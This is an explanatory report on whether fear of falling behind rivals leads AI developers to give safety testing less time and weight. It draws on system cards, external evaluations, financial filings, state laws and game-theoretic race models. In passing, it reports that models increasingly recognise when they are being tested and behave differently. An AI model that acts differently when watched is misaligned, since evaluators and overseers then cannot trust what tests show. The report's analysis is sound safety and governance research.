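# Whether fear of falling behind leads organisations to give AI safety testing a lower priority

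## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that build artificial intelligence test new models for dangers before releasing them. Testing takes time, and when several companies launch competing models within weeks of each other, a delay can leave one of them behind. Many researchers argue that a developer afraid of falling behind will therefore test less than it otherwise would. Some developers have worried about this too. The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns that the last stage of work on human-level AI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, that races create pressure to deploy systems before anyone has tested them adequately.

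The claim has three steps, each causing the next. An organisation believes that delay would harm it. It therefore gives safety assessment (all the work of finding out whether a system is dangerous and whether its protections work) less time, money or authority over the release. The assessment then misses hazards that a fuller one would have caught.

A company may compete hard and still think that a month's delay matters little. It may also fear the delay but protect its testing because it fears a public disaster more. For such reasons, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects the idea that competition always reduces safety. Liability, coordination between rivals and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome, so the effect has to be shown in each setting.

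The claim that less thorough testing leads to missed hazards also needs its own evidence, because proof that a company cut its testing does not by itself show that its product was more dangerous. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, which supports the claim. But they also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, in which case another week of the same tests might reveal very little.

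### What the organisation fears losing

People who say that their side cannot wait may mean different things. One fear is that the firm will lose its customers and investors and go under. Another is that a rival state will gain an economic or military advantage over their nation. A third is that a less careful rival will win and do something terrible with the technology. People call the extreme forms of all three "existential" stakes, which hides the differences between them.

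Much of the literature treats commercial competition and rivalry between states together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, uses a single category, "competitive dynamics", for states and developers that rush for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the rivalry between the United States and China in addition to commercial competition among a handful of companies.

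The fears are worth separating because they predict different behaviour. A firm that fears for its revenue should worry less once it has a comfortable lead, or if a law slows all competitors equally. That law would not reassure a government worried about a foreign power the law doesn't cover. Someone who sincerely fears a reckless rival may hurry out of concern for safety, accepting thinner testing as the smaller danger. That fear should fade if they trust the leading company. Public statements are a poor guide to which fear motivates a firm, because a firm worried about its revenue has good reason to talk about national security instead.

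### How a developer assesses a new model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its recent models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and describes most of the stages of safety testing that a developer could cut.

Safety testing starts with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Some of these are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many run automatically, such as a set of virology questions that include images, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts had averaged 0.221. Others need people. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded their plans.

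Red teaming comes next, though in practice the stages overlap. People or programs attack the system, or try to misuse it, to find its failures. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which stands for help that saves an expert meaningful time.

Testers then have to find out whether the protections hold. Fable and Mythos show how this differs from testing capabilities. They are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the newer version. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Testing Mythos shows what the model can do, but testers have to attack Fable to learn whether an ordinary user could get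 at those capabilities.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but developers also bring in external evaluators, usually by voluntary agreement. One is METR, a nonprofit that studies how far AI systems can work on their own. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement, to examine whether the model could automate AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text.

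The developer then decides whether to release the model. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and which protections each level of risk requires. Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, rules out releasing a model that reaches its "high" level of risk. Test results are only part of the basis for such decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert advice, market analyses and experience with models already in use. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way for outsiders to validate a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before the model is released.

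The last stage is the system card, the developer's report on the tests, risks and protections. Anthropic publishes one alongside each model release.

### Five signs of a lower priority

If fear of falling behind does weaken assessment, it should leave marks on these stages. An investigator could look for five.

1. **Shorter tests.** Evaluators get days for work that used to take weeks. Journalists have reported cuts of this kind at AI companies.
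2. **Fewer resources.** The testing team loses staff, computing power or access to the model while the work it has to cover grows. A test can keep its place on the calendar and still shrink in this way.
3. **Tests on an unfinished version.** Developers save "snapshots" of a model during training, and a test of an early snapshot may miss what later training adds.
4. **Results that cannot stop a release.** The tests take place, but the launch date stands whatever they find, or the findings never reach the people who set it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* treats this as a feature of how AI companies work, in which the concerns of safety researchers may have no influence on decisions made under competitive pressure.
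5. **Reports that come late or never.** The system card appears weeks after the model, or the developer publishes none. Outsiders can check this sign most easily, since it needs only two dates.

None of the signs is conclusive, and the third is the easiest to misread. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) gives observations dated September 23 on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. METR also refers readers to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which covers the same snapshot and draws on much more internal information. Without that assessment, the summary would look like a test of an unfinished product. A developer can also have a good technical reason for using an early version. A finished model tends to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers its score on tests of dangerous knowledge,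 so for several of its biology tests Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse. An early snapshot should worry an investigator when the developer never repeats the important tests on the final version and cannot explain why the difference is harmless.

The fourth sign is also complicated, because a test result can change a release without delaying it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The test results clearly influenced those releases, but only a case with no quick remedy would show whether companies would hold a model back because of them.

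### Explanations that have nothing to do with rivals

Even where the signs are clear, they may have a cause other than competition, most obviously automation. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a company may finish the same tests in much less time. The number of days spent testing is then a bad measure. Changes in the work that still depends on people are more informative, such as expert red teaming and trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model. If that work also shrank, automation is a less convincing explanation.

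Small updates may also need less testing. Anthropic says that for models which do not push the frontier, it may leave out some of the most laborious studies because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable up to a point, since a developer that has watched a similar model in use for months knows more than it did the first time. But the developer decides what counts as small. Mythos 5.2 was numbered as a minor revision of a model released ten weeks earlier, yet METR judged it a substantial step up on tasks whose results a computer can check. An investigator would want a measure of the change in capability that does not rely on the version number.

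Expertise is scarce as well. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran what it called a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest in software. These could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish one through testing alone. More days with the same tasks would not have solved that problem. This scarcity doesn't entirely excuse the developers, however, because a shortage of good tests may itself be a delayed effect of the race if the industry has spent years putting its money and best people into capability.

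The last alternative explanation concerns comparisons between companies. If more cautious developers release later, caution may not be the reason, and faster firms may not have gained their speed by doing less safety work. A cautious firm may be slow because it has fewer chips, fewer engineers or a weaker model, or because it did not choose the release date itself. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for this, to allow time to assess what the model could do. The model was released to the public on July 9. That delay is therefore not evidence that OpenAI was patient or indifferent to competitors.

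### The missing comparison

All of these difficulties arise because nobody can directly compare the priority a company gives safety testing under competitive pressure with the priority it would have given testing without that pressure. Doing so would require observing the same company, with the same model and staff, in a world where it had no rivals.

Researchers cannot observe how the same company would have acted without competitors, and every substitute for that comparison is flawed. They can compare a company with its own past, but its models and testing methods will have changed along with the competition. They can also compare what it did with what it had planned. If a written plan allowed eight weeks for testing and the company launched after three, the plan serves as an estimate of what it would have done without competitors, though a firm that expects a race may write short plans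 to begin with. Laboratory experiments can control who faces a rival, but the participants are not running an AI company. The best evidence would probably be an internal record that includes a shortened test, a competitor's launch date and the reason for the change, but such records seldom become public.

A company that cut its testing short might have done so even without competitors, so a short test does not prove the claim. A long delay does not refute it either, because a company that waited three months might have waited six if it had been alone.

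### What the International AI Safety Report claims

The main international review of the subject is modest by that standard. Bengio and colleagues place the problem among market failures, under a heading that states as fact that "competition intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs". Below it, they write more tentatively that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Countries may face a similar choice between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable steps.

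These statements describe companies' incentives, specifically what a company stands to lose by testing for longer. They do not establish how often companies have tested less as a result. The eight works cited in support also concern incentives. Four build or propose mathematical models of technology races, and the others are policy arguments and a review of AI companies' published safety research and their incentives to do it. The passage gives no figures for how long any developer tested a model, or for how testing time changed when a rival was about to launch.

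Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence so far on whether these work in the long run. The review's list of remaining gaps includes how far companies are keeping their voluntary commitments and what obstacles prevent them from doing so fully.

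## What waiting costs a developer and what a rushed release costs it

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an incentive to hurry but does not estimate its value in money. Some financial figures became public in October 2026, when Anthropic filed the prospectus required before a company sells shares on an American stock exchange. These figures give a rough idea of the costs, but they come from one unusually successful company, and other developers' costs may differ.

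### What a developer loses by waiting

The most direct loss from waiting is in sales. Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week. Holding back a new model puts only part of that revenue at risk, because customers keep paying for the old ones.

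A developer that releases late mostly risks slower growth. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others. But Mowshowitz also mentions a problem with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so this quarter alone doesn't show how much a weaker model slows growth. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion during this supposedly bad period.

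A late model may also sell for less. Discounts and lower prices on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggests this may reflect price cuts by competitors. Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some customers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

Developers have also already committed to heavy spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, not counting an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Investors expect a return on this spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic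 are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions.

Still, a few extra weeks of testing would not bankrupt Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate with no revenue, although those expenses will grow as its commitments fall due. If its leaders think that delay threatens the firm's survival, they must be thinking of a slower decline in which it permanently loses its place among the top developers.

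How likely that is depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list the usual advantages in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The first company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who then find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, add that a large model costs a lot to train but very little to supply to one more customer. The biggest seller therefore has the lowest average cost, which pushes the market towards monopoly.

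But Askell and colleagues also describe the advantages of coming second. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. Some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues leave this question open for AI and analyse the more pessimistic case, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

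Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as closer to the pessimistic case. The company plans to use its models to build better models, and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A week lost now would then also delay every later model. This is a weaker argument for releasing early than it looks, because a developer can use a model internally while still testing it for public release. Testing slows the research only if the company makes its own staff wait for the tests to finish before using the model.

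A company that gets ahead can hire scarce researchers before its rivals do, but rushing can drive staff away. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because of safety concerns. Mills reports that he has since given talks to current OpenAI employees.

Caution can also bring political trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety might provoke a backlash or unusually harsh regulation. That risk comes from being known as the cautious company, though, and one more week of testing would hardly change it.

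### What a harmful release costs

Economists who study product safety generally expect companies to do a fair amount of testing without being forced to, and Askell and colleagues explain why. Buyers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay less for the unsafe one or refuse to buy it. A serious failure damages the company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits from victims and burdensome rules from governments. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good reason to avoid these consequences.

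Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation in the paper is that established industries have to pay for more of the harm they cause. Regulation, liability and customers' choices together keep safety at or above a level that most people find acceptable.

That floor may be lower for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, and even its developer may struggle to measure how dangerous it is, so an overconfident company can spend too little on safety in good faith. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. Very rapid progress would make these problems worse, because customers and courts act only after harm happens.

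Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Without insurance, the company would have to pay from its own assets, which is frightening enough to encourage care, but once those assets are gone, the victims bear the rest. A disaster that does damage worth ten times the company's assets costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Mills mentions President Trump among those who point to civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe AI. The argument from civil liability is more convincing for accidents a company could survive.

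Companies may also care about harm they will never have to pay for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This permits the directors to fund testing that profit alone would not justify, though the duty to balance doesn't specify how long to test. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They say they don't believe this, but use the assumption to study a kind of worst case.

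### Fines and audits under state law

Three American states have passed laws that can penalise developers of the most powerful models for how they manage safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws and shows that they are very similar. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

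| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
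| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

These fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that might pay them. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes and $3 million in under 25. New York's legislature originally set the fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90% in an amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original $10 million fine would have equalled less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue.

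The fines also do not apply to short testing alone. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company that tests for one week instead of eight can be fined under this section only if it promised more than a week in its framework or misdescribes its testing. A developer could therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

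The New York and Illinois laws also do not give injured people a new right to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law also leaves civil penalties to the state's attorney general, but lets certain employees sue if their company retaliates against them for raising concerns.

The Illinois audits may matter more than the fines. From 2028 an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor's report must describe every material deviation and the developer's reason for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

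An audit might reveal that a company shortened a promised test because a rival was about to launch. But the auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, not whether the model is safe, and a company that never promised the test has no deviation to explain. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of suitable auditors at first, since people who understand AI safety often have no experience of formal audits, and experienced auditors often don't understand AI safety.

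### How long should a company test? An invented example

A simple calculation shows how these costs work against each other. All the numbers in it are invented.

A company has finished a model and must decide how many weeks, t, to test it. Each week of delay costs D. The model has a serious flaw with probability q, and releasing it unfixed would cause harm H. The company would bear a share b of that harm, through losses such as lawsuits and lost customers. Testing finds flaws at a rate λ, so a flaw remains hidden after t weeks with probability e^(−λt). For simplicity, a flaw costs nothing to fix once testers have found it.

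The company's expected cost is the cost of the delay plus the expected cost of a flaw that slips through:

C(t) = Dt + bqHe^(−λt)

Every extra week adds the same amount, D. The benefit of testing shrinks as time goes on, because testers have probably found the flaw by then if there was one. At time t, testing reduces the expected loss at a rate of bqλHe^(−λt) a week. The company should stop when that rate has fallen to D. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the best testing time:

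t* = (1/λ) ln(bqλH / D)

If bqλH is smaller than D, the logarithm is negative and the best testing time is zero, because even the first day of testing would cost more than it would be expected to save.

Suppose q is 5%, λ is 0.5, H is $20 billion and b is a quarter, so a released flaw would cost the company $5 billion. A week's delay costs $20 million, or roughly 1.5% of what Anthropic earns in a week. The best testing time is then 3.7 weeks, which leaves a 0.8% chance of releasing the model with the flaw.

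If a competitor now announces a similar model, raising the cost of delay to $80 million a week, the best testing time drops to 0.9 weeks and the chance of releasing a flawed model rises to 3.2%, even though the model and the tests haven't changed. This is the simplest form of the argument that competition shortens testing, and it doesn't assume that anyone is reckless or acting in bad faith.

Competition is only one reason for short tests in this example. If the company bore all of the harm instead of a quarter, it would test for 6.4 weeks when waiting costs the original $20 million a week. So its tests were already too short from the public's point of view before the competitor appeared. Even 6.4 weeks may be too short, because a sale that the company loses to a rival is not lost to society.

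Under the same formula, if the company had to pay a $1 million fine on top of its $5 billion loss whenever it released a flawed model, the best testing time would grow by only about four minutes.

Better tests have a much larger effect. If testers found flaws four times as fast, the company would need only 1.6 weeks of testing, and the chance of a flawed release would fall to 0.2%. Short testing may therefore reflect automation rather than a lower priority for safety. Poor tests can also lead to short testing. When λ is below 0.08, the best testing time is zero, so a company that no longer trusts its tests, perhaps because its models can detect when they are being tested, has a financial reason to skip them.

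### When the company's survival is at stake

Suppose next that the company is worth $500 billion and its leaders believe each week of delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing all of it. The expected cost of a week is then $500 million, not counting ordinary lost sales, and at that cost the best testing time is zero.

A much weaker belief would be enough to rule out testing. Testing stops being worthwhile once a week's delay costs more than $125 million, which for a company of this size is the expected loss from one extra chance in 4,000 of ruin. No forecaster could measure such a small probability. Two sensible executives could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten, in which case one would test for weeks and the other would not test at all.

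But a disaster can also destroy a company. If a released flaw would cost this one its entire $500 billion, and delay remains as dangerous as before, the best testing time rises to 6.4 weeks. That is longer than in the original case, where survival was not at stake.

| What the leaders believe | Cost of a week's delay | Company's loss from a released flaw | Best testing time | Chance of releasing a flaw |
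|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $20 million | $5 billion | 3.7 weeks | 0.8% |
| A rival is close | $80 million | $5 billion | 0.9 weeks | 3.2% |
| Delay could ruin the company | $500 million | $5 billion | 0 | 5% |
| Delay or a flaw could ruin it | $500 million | $500 billion | 6.4 weeks | 0.2% |

If a company cares only about avoiding ruin, its size does not affect how long it should test. If s is the chance of ruin that each week of delay adds, and r is the chance that a released flaw would ruin the company, the testing time that minimises the chance of ruin is t* = (1/λ) ln(qλr / s). When s is 0.1 percentage points, this is 6.4 weeks for leaders who are certain that a flaw would be fatal, 1.8 weeks for those who put that chance at 10%, and zero for those who put it below 4%.

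High stakes alone therefore don't favour haste. The choice depends on whether leaders find it more believable that they will lose the company by falling behind or by causing a catastrophe, and there are reasons to think they will often find falling behind more believable. A rival's launch has a date and affects the next quarter's accounts, whereas leaders may never have seen a catastrophe caused by their own model. Some leaders do take catastrophe very seriously, however. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

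Even a belief like that may not lead to longer tests. Amodei's estimate is about AI in general, but the testing decision depends on the danger from the company's own next model. Leaders may also think that if they wait, a rival will release something just as dangerous. Their own testing would then prevent much less harm than the formula assumes, while the company would lose just as much by delaying. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear in its prospectus that it will not slow down alone and thinks that most such measures must cover the whole industry.

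### When rivals could afford to be careful together

Much of the cost of delay is business lost to competitors who did not wait. A developer that tested for another month would lose far less if its competitors did the same. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer that all of them take care, but each expects to do better by being less careful. They stress that companies could cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

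In their analysis, a company compares four outcomes. Let W be what it gains if both it and its rival are careful, X if it alone is careful, Y if only the rival is, and Z if neither is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, then it should be careful when

pW + (1 − p)X > pY + (1 − p)Z

A company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival more, which raises p. It is also more likely to be careful if it gains more when both are careful, loses less when it alone is careful, gains less by exploiting a careful rival, or does worse when both are careless.

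Some invented values show how the conditions interact. Say a company gains 6 if it and its rival are both careful (W), 0 if only it is careful (X), 8 if only its rival is careful (Y) and 2 if neither is (Z). Cutting corners then pays better however much the company trusts its rival. If a law or angry customers reduce Y to 5, being careful pays better for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If carelessness on both sides also becomes less profitable, reducing Z to 1, that threshold falls to one-half.

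Penalties and trust can partly replace each other. Fines, lawsuits and customers who refuse unsafe products make carelessness less profitable. A company that lets outsiders see what it does builds trust by giving its rivals a reason to expect it to be careful. Askell and colleagues list opening AI development to more oversight as one of four strategies, along with correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems, and rewarding those who meet higher standards.

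The paper's examples from other industries suggest that voluntary schemes need outside enforcement. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally rate above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

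Vipra and Korinek note that developers in a market with few companies may be able to take fuller account of accidents and misuse, because they feel less pressure to release quickly. But Vipra and Korinek also recommend that regulators set safety standards for the most capable models, because a company with few competitors has less to fear from dissatisfied customers.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. Real companies choose between many degrees of care, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks it. They may also be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. And a company can test too little without deciding to, because it did not foresee the consequences of spending so little on safety.

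## What mathematical models of technology races predict

In race models, rivals make choices too, whereas the formula for how long one company should test treated a rival only as something that increases the loss from waiting. Two or more competitors choose between speed and safety, and whoever finishes first usually gains the most. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

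### A leader that cuts corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers extend or dispute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

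A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the team's loss from the rival's success. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Or the runner-up can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, in which case its AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays when

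s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without provoking the runner-up. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%, although nobody's skill has changed. If the leader instead chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up's expected payoff would be 0.36 from letting it win and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution without being overtaken.

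Enmity (e) represents how far a competitor sees losing as a threat to its existence. A firm that expects to go under if it comes second has an e close to 1, and so does a government that expects a rival state to dominate it. The leader is limited by the runner-up's e rather than its own, so a company can come under pressure because its competitor is desperate, even when its own survival is not in doubt.

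A team that fears only a rival's carelessness loses nothing when the rival wins safely, so its e is 0. It would never overtake a leader if winning meant taking fewer precautions than that leader. It would hurry only if it expected the rival to be less careful than itself. People who say they must win because others are reckless are therefore making a claim about the others' precautions, and outsiders can sometimes check that claim.

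*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to companies and suggests two reasons they might prefer a rival's success to a disaster, either of which would put e below 1. Being first may not be a great advantage, or a disaster might damage the wider economy on which they all depend.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk across many possible races. In each race, a team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, so the risk is lower. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

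| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. If every team knows everyone's capability, the enmity between teams (e) is 1 and the maximum capability (μ) is 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This is because the leader's average lead over the second-best team shrinks as teams are added, and a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it falls from 0.67 to 0.33. But when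 skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to end in "doom" but delays its arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole spends a larger share of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

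Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a year earlier. In his model (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and its owner more likely to win. But beyond some unknown point the technology destroys everyone, so the danger depends on the player with the loosest restrictions.

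In any stable outcome where players do not randomise, all of them have equally loose restrictions, because a player with tighter restrictions than the loosest one gives up strength without making anybody safer. The player that cares most about winning determines how loose the restrictions are.

Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Let N be the number of players, π the value of winning relative to the cost of a catastrophe, and α a measure of how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. Unless the players drop all restraint, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is

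1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

If the benefit of winning is only a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do (π = 0.1) and the contest heavily favours the strongest developer (α = 30), the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A single developer would have no one to beat, so it would stay within the level it knew to be safe.

A player that loosens its restrictions gains a better chance of winning but also makes a catastrophe more likely. The gain shrinks as players join, because a little extra strength is less likely to be enough to beat all of them. But the main harm the player risks is its own death, which is just as bad for it however many others die too. Polborn's result holds as long as no player would gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

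The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what an additional competitor changes. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, another competitor narrows the leader's lead. In that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Neither happens in Polborn's model, where players have no head starts and do not draw on a common pool. Polborn's model also applies one threshold to all technologies, so ten developed with equally little care are no more dangerous than two. If every developer could cause its own separate accident, the total risk might rise even while each developer became more careful.

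Gan (2026) examines that possibility in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. If every additional lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, the competitive incentive to hurry is strongest with three labs and weaker with four or five. Individual labs may then slow down, much as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rises with each added lab in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

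Gan's main version instead holds the total danger fixed at any given speed and divides it among the labs. As the number of labs grows, each lab ignores more of the danger it creates. Labs use 11% of their computing power for research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the model's maximum, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

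Real AI companies train separate systems, any of which might cause an accident, and they compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers. Both facts suggest that more developers mean more danger overall. But another developer could increase the overall danger without causing any existing company to test less, and the mathematical models make conflicting predictions about how additional developers affect the priority each organisation gives to safety. The models agree more about the effect of going from one developer to two, because a single developer has no rival to outpace.

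### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm gains 10 if it builds AGI first without a catastrophe, and loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, building AGI has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 for the firm, so a firm with no rivals would not build it.

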